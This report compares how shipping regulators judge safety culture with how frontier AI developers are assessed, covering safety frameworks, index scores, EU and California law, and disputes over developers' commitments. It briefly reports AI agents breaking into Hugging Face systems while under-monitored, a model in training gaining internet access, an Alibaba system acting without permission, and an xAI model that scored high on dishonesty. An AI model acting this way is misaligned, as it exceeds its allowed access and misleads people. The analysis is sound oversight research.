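Most customers and regulators would choose serious ship accidents as the outcome to predict, but these are so rare that a test needs a great deal of data. If one type of company has serious accidents at a rate of 1 per 100 ships a year and another at 2 per 100, a study needs about 2,300 ship-years for each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That means following roughly 770 ships from each type of company for three years. Researchers may therefore use more frequent events, such as deficiencies or near misses. This can be reasonable if those events are known to go with accidents, but the test is circular if the assessor used the same deficiencies to classify the company.

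### How many warnings would be right

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when the type it looks for is uncommon. Imagine 1,000 shipping companies, of which 100 are avoiders. A test catches 80 per cent of the avoiders and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other companies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiders** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Other companies** | 90 | 810 | 900 |
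| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The test flags 170 companies, but only 80 of them (47 per cent) are avoiders. The other 90 are false alarms, which outnumber the correct flags because there are nine times as many non-avoiders as avoiders. Only 20 of the 830 companies that the test doesn't flag are avoiders, so an unflagged company is very probably not one.

The same test's warnings are less likely to be right if avoiders are rarer. With 20 avoiders among the 1,000 companies, it would catch 16 and wrongly flag 98 others, so only 14 per cent of its warnings would be right. An assessor needs to know both how accurate a test is and how common avoiders are to judge how far to trust a warning.

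A second test helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose the assessor flags the 170 companies from inspection records and then interviews their crews, and that the interviews are as accurate as the records, with independent errors. The assessor would correctly identify 64 of the 80 avoiders and wrongly classify 9 of the 90 other companies as avoiders. Of the companies classified as avoiders after both tests, 88 per cent would be avoiders, but 36 of the original 100 avoiders would have been missed.

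A test that identifies avoiders can still miss most of the companies that go on to have accidents. Suppose that each year 3 per cent of avoiders and 1 per cent of other companies have a serious accident. The 1,000 companies would then have an average of 12 accidents a year, with 3.3 among the 170 that the first test flagged and 8.7 among the 830 that it cleared. A flagged company would be nearly twice as likely to have an accident as a cleared one. Yet if inspectors visited all 170 flagged companies and prevented every accident there, almost three quarters of the accidents would still happen.

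## What can be observed about AI developers

Shipping assessors can draw on thousands of public inspections a year. There is nothing comparable for the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Most of the evidence about them comes from documents they write themselves, and the rest from outside testers, journalists, courts and former employees.

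### Signals and their shipping counterparts

| Signal at an AI developer | Nearest counterpart in shipping | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework: a published policy on which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear | Safety management system | The developer decides most of the content and can rewrite it |
| Model safety report: the developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found | A tanker operator's self-assessment for its customers | Customers have no routine inspection reports to compare it with |
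| Kept and broken commitments | Departures from the company's own procedures | Outsiders usually find them by comparing public statements |
| Outside evaluators' access to models | Tanker inspections for oil companies | The developer decides who tests the model, and may pay them |
| Incident disclosure | Casualty and near-miss reports | An incident inside a developer's own systems is easier to hide than a grounding |
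| Channels for staff to raise concerns | The designated person ashore | The laws that require them are very recent |
| Legal audits | ISM Code audits | There is hardly any record of results yet |

Frontier safety frameworks have similar outlines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists what they share, including timetables for testing, oversight of whether the company follows its policy, and rules for updating it. But AI developers have had much more freedom to choose what they promise than shipping companies, whose safety management systems must contain what the ISM Code prescribes.

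Because of this freedom, an assessor needs to distinguish between breaking a commitment and withdrawing it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI broke a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Anthropic withdrew a commitment in February 2026, when it removed from its framework the promise to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons at length. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

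Withdrawing a commitment is a reason to trust a company's other promises less, even though it is not a breach. It also matters more than a change to a ship's manual, because a shipping company that rewrites its manual must still obey the SOLAS convention, while a developer that drops a promise may not be bound by any other rule on the subject.

Some commitments are easy for an outsider to check. In 2025, somebody twice made unauthorised changes to the standing instructions that xAI gives Grok, and after one of them the chatbot made racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and promising to update them regularly. When the Future of Life Institute checked for its 2026 index, the last update was from December 2025. Either the instructions had not changed for months or xAI had stopped keeping its promise, and an assessor could ask the company which it was.

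Outside testing of AI models is less independent than SIRE's tanker inspections, which the customers' association runs. AI developers choose their own evaluators and, according to the index, some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay them. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they studied had committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI disclosed that one model was in broad use inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it, so the tests could not have prevented harm during that period.

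Incident reports are as ambiguous as near-miss reports at sea, so the response to an incident is often better evidence than the incident. For example, one of Alibaba Cloud's AI systems acted without permission, but the index's reviewers credited the company for handling the problem properly.

### Twelve safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored and ranked the frameworks of the 12 companies that had done so. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published nothing and received no score, although they had done less to keep the promise than the lowest-ranked company.

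The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas:

- *risk identification*, such as looking for dangers nobody has listed yet;
- *risk analysis and evaluation*, such as defining how much risk is acceptable;
- *risk treatment*, such as preventing the theft or misuse of a model;
- *risk governance*, such as deciding who can stop a release.

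Each criterion earns a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". The score for each area is a weighted average of its criteria, and the four areas count equally towards the total. Anthropic's total, for example, is

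$$\frac{26 + 21 + 41 + 49}{4} \approx 34 \text{ per cent}.$$

This was the highest total, followed by OpenAI's 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so low totals are unsurprising. But they calculated that a company could reach 54 per cent, three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

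The companies could improve most by copying one another in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI developers don't need to invent these roles. Yet eight of the 12 companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

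Three of the governance criteria concern culture. The first is whether the company's leaders express a commitment to managing risk, and four companies scored 50 per cent on it. The second, called "risk culture", covers how the company builds attention to risk into everyday work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. The third is whether staff can speak up. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent, partly for promising anonymous reporting, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent.

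The chipmaker NVIDIA had the highest score for risk culture, 75 per cent. It wrote that it builds awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviews teams about early warning signs and holds regular safety drills. xAI scored 50 per cent for writing that it might survey its employees. The survey would ask how they expect AI to develop, not whether they dare to report a problem.

All these scores are for documents, not conduct. The researchers didn't watch NVIDIA's drills or find out whether xAI ever ran its survey. They point out that companies with strong practices may publish little about them, and that others may not follow the impressive frameworks they publish. They also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was a good one, so a company can earn points for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold is too high to catch them.

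Eight of the 12 companies wrote almost nothing about risk culture in one document, but that isn't enough to conclude that they have poor safety cultures. Judging a company's safety culture from documents alone is like judging a shipping company's from its manuals without boarding a ship.

The scores depend on judgement too. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so a kappa calculated from the final scores would not measure how well the researchers agreed independently. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can score the frameworks again and compare. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

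A score can soon become outdated. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its framework, which version 3 has since replaced. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the study was under way, and lost points on several criteria as a result. xAI wrote in February 2025 that it "would" do certain things, but changed this to "may" in August. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils involved in governing risk with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still exist, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which bodies to ask about.

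### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Since 2024, it has published four editions of an index that grades AI companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third edition, which graded eight companies in December 2025. The latest, from July 2026, grades nine.

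The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect later events. The evidence includes model safety reports, test results, lawsuits, news reports and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. A panel of seven experts then graded each company from A+ to F in each area, though not every expert graded every area. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

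Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for *existential safety*, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and no company got above a D+ in that category.

The evidence closest to safety culture concerns whistleblowing. The institute's staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four companies averaged 0.5 or less. No company earned a point for checking for retaliation after an investigation had ended, or for measuring how well its reporting system works. Without measuring how well the system works, a developer can't tell whether it receives few reports because there are few problems or because staff are afraid to report them.

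A separate indicator covers what happened to people who spoke up. Meta's case is the clearest because the company acted openly. It enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about her time there. She faces a penalty of 50,000 dollars for each breach. The case doesn't concern AI, but it could discourage Meta's engineers from speaking up.

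Other cases are harder to interpret. A Google DeepMind engineer claims that the company fired him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies. A British judge rejected another Google employee's claim that the company had punished her for whistleblowing. An assessor should therefore record such accusations as open questions until a court or an investigation settles them. The institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers counted this slightly in the companies' favour, while others thought there was nothing to evaluate.

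### The companies' answers and weaknesses of the method

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, although Z.ai skipped the section on whistleblowing. Their answers added facts that outsiders couldn't have found. Meta, for instance, said it was developing a confidential channel for reporting serious AI risks, and that all reports would reach its chief AI officer. Google doesn't publish its whistleblowing policy, so its good score depends heavily on what it told the institute. The institute acknowledges that it can't check such claims and has to assume they are true.

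A company that doesn't answer the survey is at a disadvantage, because the institute gives a zero for any item it has no information on. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering is unlikely to be the whole reason, since reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Still, a low score on the index doesn't reliably show whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little.

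Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's goals more than safety. One is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could manage its hazards carefully and still receive a lower grade for opposing a ban.

Comparisons between countries are also difficult. Chinese regulators require companies to assess the security of some AI services before release, and can fine companies or suspend their services. The institute suggests this may partly explain why Chinese developers make few voluntary commitments. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to take into account, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still scored low because they had no published framework.

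The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so nobody outside it can test whether the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Outsiders could check this if the institute published the individual grades without names.

Culture also has very little influence on the overall grade. Only one indicator, on reporting culture, is mainly about it. This is one of four indicators in one of six areas, so if reviewers weighted the four equally, it would count for

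$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 4 \text{ per cent}$$

of the total. One of the indicators for safety frameworks also touches on culture, but the institute itself says that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

Five companies appear in both evaluations:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: total | Stelling and colleagues: governance | Future of Life Institute: overall | Future of Life Institute: governance |
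|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The overall rankings are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their narrower scope. Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while Google DeepMind scores better when an evaluator also counts safety research and other publications.

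This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. An assessor who adds the two results together therefore counts some of the same facts twice. The field is also small, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who co-wrote the framework study, had earlier written a paper on managing AI risk with David Krueger, one of the institute's seven reviewers. These links don't make the results wrong, but two evaluators with no shared collaborators or material would provide a better test.

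### What developers must disclose by law

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and they track and report serious incidents. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers are supposed to release a model only if all the serious risks are at acceptable levels.

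Outside assessors will see only part of this information. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to what developers send to the AI Office. Similarly, an ISM audit report goes to the company and the flag state but not to the public.

The European Commission began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to a model and recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This is the closest AI regulation has come to port state control. A developer that wants to sell in Europe can't choose a more lenient inspector, and recalling a model would resemble detaining a ship.

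California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company that tests a model after four months has broken a promise to test every three months, but probably not a promise to test "as appropriate". In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its existing safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered the more comprehensive. If a company has both kinds of document, an assessor can compare them to see what it promises beyond its legal duties, though those voluntary promises are also the easiest to withdraw.

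SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both protect employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Compliance with the update requirement is easy to check. A similar rule might be useful in shipping, where some company offices leave crews' reports unanswered.

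Illinois also requires independent audits. These could provide evidence, missing from both evaluations, of whether a developer does what it has written down. But they could have the same weaknesses as ISM audits if developers choose and pay the auditors, or if the auditors check only paperwork. Anthropic's version 2.2 already provided for an outside review about once a year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

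### Staff surveys and culture assessments

No AI developer appears to have published a survey of its safety climate, and there seems to be no independent assessment of any developer's safety culture based on access to its staff. The strongest sign of this is in the Future of Life Institute's index, which describes best practice as an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, although a good result would have helped their grades. Developers may run surveys without publishing the results.

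The 70 per cent standard would be a useful start, but a company could meet it even if the people most likely to discover a danger were afraid to report it. If a developer has 2,000 employees and the 60 who test its models for dangerous capabilities are all afraid to report what they find, 97 per cent of staff could still agree with the statement. Developers should therefore publish separate results for the teams that test models and decide on releases, as long as those teams are large enough to protect people's identities.

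Existing rules on culture require much less than a survey. Under the EU's code, developers commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, which a company could do with an annual email even if nobody read it. CSET adds that companies should allow staff to challenge decisions internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer could put the code into practice, also has a heading for risk culture.

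Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose a more demanding approach in which regulators would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of disaster. Developers would have to show that they stay below it before building or releasing a high-risk model. The paper's illustrative limit for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Most of the evidence would be technical, such as tests of the model's behaviour, but developers could also present evidence about their organisation, including its safety culture.

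The proposal is attractive mainly because it places the burden of proof on the developer. At present, an outsider has to find signs of neglect in documents the company has written. Under the proposal, a company that couldn't show how it treats bad news would have a weaker case for releasing its model.

No assessment of culture can show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. Culture scores were only a weak guide even to emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants, which are far more common than catastrophes. A culture assessment would be more useful for judging whether to trust the technical evidence. If a developer reports that a model failed to help with a biological weapon, the regulator needs to know whether the testers could have reported the opposite result without risking their jobs. Confidential interviews with those testers would show this better than a company-wide score.

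## Whether the three types fit AI developers

Nobody appears to have classified AI developers by avoidance, minimal compliance and genuine safety culture. David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) is the natural starting point, although it is about how such a culture could form in AI rather than which companies have one.

All three types are recognisable in Manheim's argument that most safety measures work only if people care about safety. Companies that don't care treat the measures as boxes to tick, avoid regulation or make it useless, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. Companies that do care can use audits, standards and risk analysis to improve.

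He expects a safety culture to be hard to build in AI, for several reasons:

- It usually requires agreement about the risks, and people in AI disagree about them.
- People take a danger seriously if they meet it often or if it could hurt them. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others.
- Other industries keep their culture alive through routines such as checklists and drills. These deal with present dangers and don't suit most AI risks.
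- AI companies took their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that want to move fast.
- The companies aren't hiring people who care about safety culture.

Manheim suggests deliberate searches for future risks, *red-teaming* (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and audits. He thinks audits help most when a company already prioritises safety, though they could also expose a company that doesn't.

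Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he believes everything stops for a safety problem. This overstates how safe the older industries are, since even good shipping companies seem to become more dangerous when money is short. Since he wrote, OpenAI has also stopped training its most capable models over a safety problem. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But headcount is a poor measure of culture, because managers can ignore a large safety team.

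Two attempts come closer to judging particular developers. The EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki, gives short verdicts on named companies alongside Hudson's five stages, but does not explain how it reached them. Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Her *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* classifies conduct rather than companies, and distinguishes between evading, ignoring and changing the rules. These categories cover only failures, and "evading" differs from avoidance because it includes a company that openly defended a doubtful reading of its own rules.

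### The case for using the types

Two papers propose assessing AI developers by something close to the distinction between minimal compliance and a genuine safety culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults before they cause incidents, and not just whether it has safety policies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws a similar lesson from nuclear power, distinguishing genuine engagement with new risks from superficial adherence to fixed procedures.

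Methods for assessing safety culture at nuclear sites could also work for AI developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear sites to review documents and study employees' attitudes, their understanding of risks, communication and the use of resources. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Manheim, reports the view that audits of safety culture should be common practice for AI developers.

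Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety science has something to offer AI, even though AI is new. They find familiar preconditions of disaster throughout the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures that accept no bad news. One example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. An assessor could have recognised that changing the assumptions was a bad response to an unwelcome fact without being an expert on bonds.

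Kroll and colleagues' argument doesn't automatically extend to everything in frontier safety frameworks. They are concerned with harms from AI systems in use and reject questions about hypothetical future systems, whereas the frameworks deal largely with extreme risks.

### Objections and replies

**Few companies.** The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers nine developers. Suppose an assessor calls three of the nine avoiders, and three of the nine later have a serious accident. Even if the labels meant nothing, chance alone would put at least two of the accidents among the three avoiders

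$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{6}{1} + \binom{3}{3}}{\binom{9}{3}} = \frac{19}{84} \approx 23\%$$

of the time. No statistical test of the types is likely to succeed with so few companies. The reply is that an assessor can study nine companies closely, reading every framework and lawsuit, as an accident investigator studies one ship. Each developer also makes many decisions about testing and release, though decisions by the same managers aren't independent evidence.

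**Few comparable accidents.** No AI developer has had a disaster like the sinking of a ferry. Assessors could count lesser incidents instead, but as with near-miss reports at sea, a higher count may only mean that a company is looking harder. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes hypothetical AI labs whose safety culture keeps notable small failures to a minimum. Assessors who looked for few failures would reward labs that hide them. Incidents can therefore show how a company treats bad news, but nobody yet knows whether companies with fewer incidents are also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

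Minimal compliance means little if a company can write its own rules and make them easy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. The problem may persist under shared rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed common capability limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

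Gallagher would prefer to have the standards set by a body like the one that sets American accounting standards, since no one thinks companies should write the accounting rules that auditors check. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. In either case, an assessor can record how strict a company's rules are separately from how well it follows them. The questions about unwelcome reports and hazards the rules don't cover apply no matter who wrote the rules.

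Nobody fully understands the hazards of AI models. A developer may not know what its own model can do, whereas an inspector knows what a working fire pump does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the "black box" nature of AI and possibly ambiguous safety goals among the difficulties for regulators who borrow from nuclear power. One method used in that industry is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said they were hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

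This objection affects judgements of risk more than of culture. A company can look for hazards it doesn't yet understand, and people can report surprising results before anyone can explain them. But an assessor will find it harder to tell a thorough search from a superficial one, because there is no known list of faults to check for.

An AI developer's conduct may change within months. Axios notes that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index between two editions published seven months apart, though more disclosure could explain part of the rise. A label based on three years of evidence, like a shipping company's grade in Europe, could describe managers who have left and policies that have been dropped. Assessors can use a shorter period and date every label, but they then have less evidence for each one.

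### Danger that grows while people follow the rules

A further objection is that companies can become more dangerous without changing type. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets for years. Each flight without a disaster made the next easier to approve, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a practice that violates safety norms comes to seem normal because it repeatedly does no visible harm.

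Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms and argue that all four are at work in AI:

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Claimed counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA had already postponed the *Challenger* launch several times | Competition makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttle flights survived damage to the seals | Developers treat past releases without a catastrophe as evidence of safety |
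| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled faults informally | Safety researchers' concerns may not influence releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the official safety analysis of the 737 MAX | Developers define and carry out the tests that are supposed to restrain them |

This can happen without bad intentions. Unlike Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculators, the people in Vaughan's account believed the launch was safe. An assessor who looks for falsified records would therefore miss the problem. A minimal compliance company could complete every required test while the results gradually came to matter less in its decisions.

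The three types can partly account for gradual change within a company. A company that accepts the same warning sign more readily each year is looking for hazards less seriously, even if its policies haven't changed. An assessor could compare its responses over time, for example by asking whether a test result that led it to postpone a release two years ago would still do so today.

The evidence that AI developers are drifting is weak so far. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often the same mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in every industry examined. If the mechanisms are that common, finding them at one developer doesn't distinguish it from others. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because engineers can measure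 a damaged seal more easily than a worrying tendency in a model, and AI developers discuss their risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

Departures of safety researchers and changes to company policies could be signs of drift or of learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at when policies change. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalising deviance. Outsiders can check this from the published versions of frameworks if they decide in advance which events count.

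### Culture is not something to install

Giving every developer a safety officer, a training course and a reporting channel may not fix these problems. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They think it develops from an organisation's history, norms and distribution of power, and that its parts don't reduce risk by predictable amounts. Stelling and colleagues note, for instance, that Anthropic promises regular security training in its framework. Such training may be useful, but an assessor can't infer from it that staff would stop an unsafe project.

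Appointing an official critic has the same limitation. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate. This had little effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or others saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic needs information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. The organisation also has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that people don't have to win the same argument each time.

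Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). An assessor would need the record of alerts to check whether they follow the rule. OpenAI also claims it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). An auditor could test that claim without warning the company first.

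### Disputes over the developers' own rules

The boundary questions about expensive rules, uncovered hazards and unwelcome reports also apply to the developers' recent conduct. A safety framework counts as a rule here only if an outsider can enforce it, which California's law has made possible since January 2026.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but it said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that can also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI has no robust way to test for that ability.

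The release fits minimal compliance if OpenAI had always read its rule narrowly, since it used the wording openly. It fits avoidance if managers believed the safeguards were required and adopted the narrower reading to release the model. Internal messages from before the release could show which is true. Genuine safety culture fits poorly on this point, because a company that couldn't measure the relevant ability could have applied the safeguards as a precaution.

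Google's case depends on which model Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, was running on. On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told Gallagher's organisation that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

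If Google knowingly gave a false description to hide missing tests, that was avoidance. If it tested the update as its framework required but published little, that fits minimal compliance. It may also have tested the new model more thoroughly than it had promised, which would be consistent with a genuine safety culture. The model's version history and the dates of the tests would show which of these happened.

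xAI's clearest case began in August 2025, when its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

The coding exception is minimal compliance if xAI decided on it before seeing the score, but looks much more like avoidance if managers invented it afterwards. No outsider could enforce the framework in 2025, so even an invented exception would have broken a promise rather than an enforceable rule. The 49 per cent could mean that xAI made its next model more honest, or that it trained the model just enough to pass. Results from a different honesty test that xAI hadn't used in training would help to show which.

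In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have required a very costly slowdown. He said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

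An organisation with a genuine safety culture could openly abandon a rule that distorts judgement. Abandoning a burdensome promise while keeping only what the law requires is typical of minimal compliance, and Gallagher considers Anthropic's separate legal framework much thinner than its voluntary one. Avoidance would fit only if staff had understated a model's capabilities to escape the old rule. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, Kaplan's reason suggests that competition drove the change, while Karnofsky's suggests that learning did. Anthropic could help settle this by asking people who don't know the original ratings to reassess older models. If they found more dangerous capabilities than the original ratings showed, the old rule probably did distort the results, and an assessor would then need to know whether anyone had distorted them deliberately.

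### Pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It then held back several kinds of work, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) links the slower pace of its releases to stricter safety requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports a separate restriction on Astra, a model then in development. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed work.

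| What the company held back | When | The company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | After the July incident | To make its research systems more secure |
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra | From 7 August, until it met stricter controls | Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To strengthen and test its training environments |
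| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced by November | It needed more time to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic: first-stage training of new advanced models | Six weeks, reported on 1 December | The decision was independent of any safety incident |

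Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's summer pauses brought significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing work it covers. No rule plainly required all of this, so the pauses look like voluntary action on a hazard, although they followed an attack on another company. Under the test applied to the Staten Island Ferry, action an organisation takes after its own disaster isn't evidence of a genuine safety culture, though it doesn't rule one out. The earlier failure to monitor fits minimal compliance if managers knew of the danger and waited because no rule required action.

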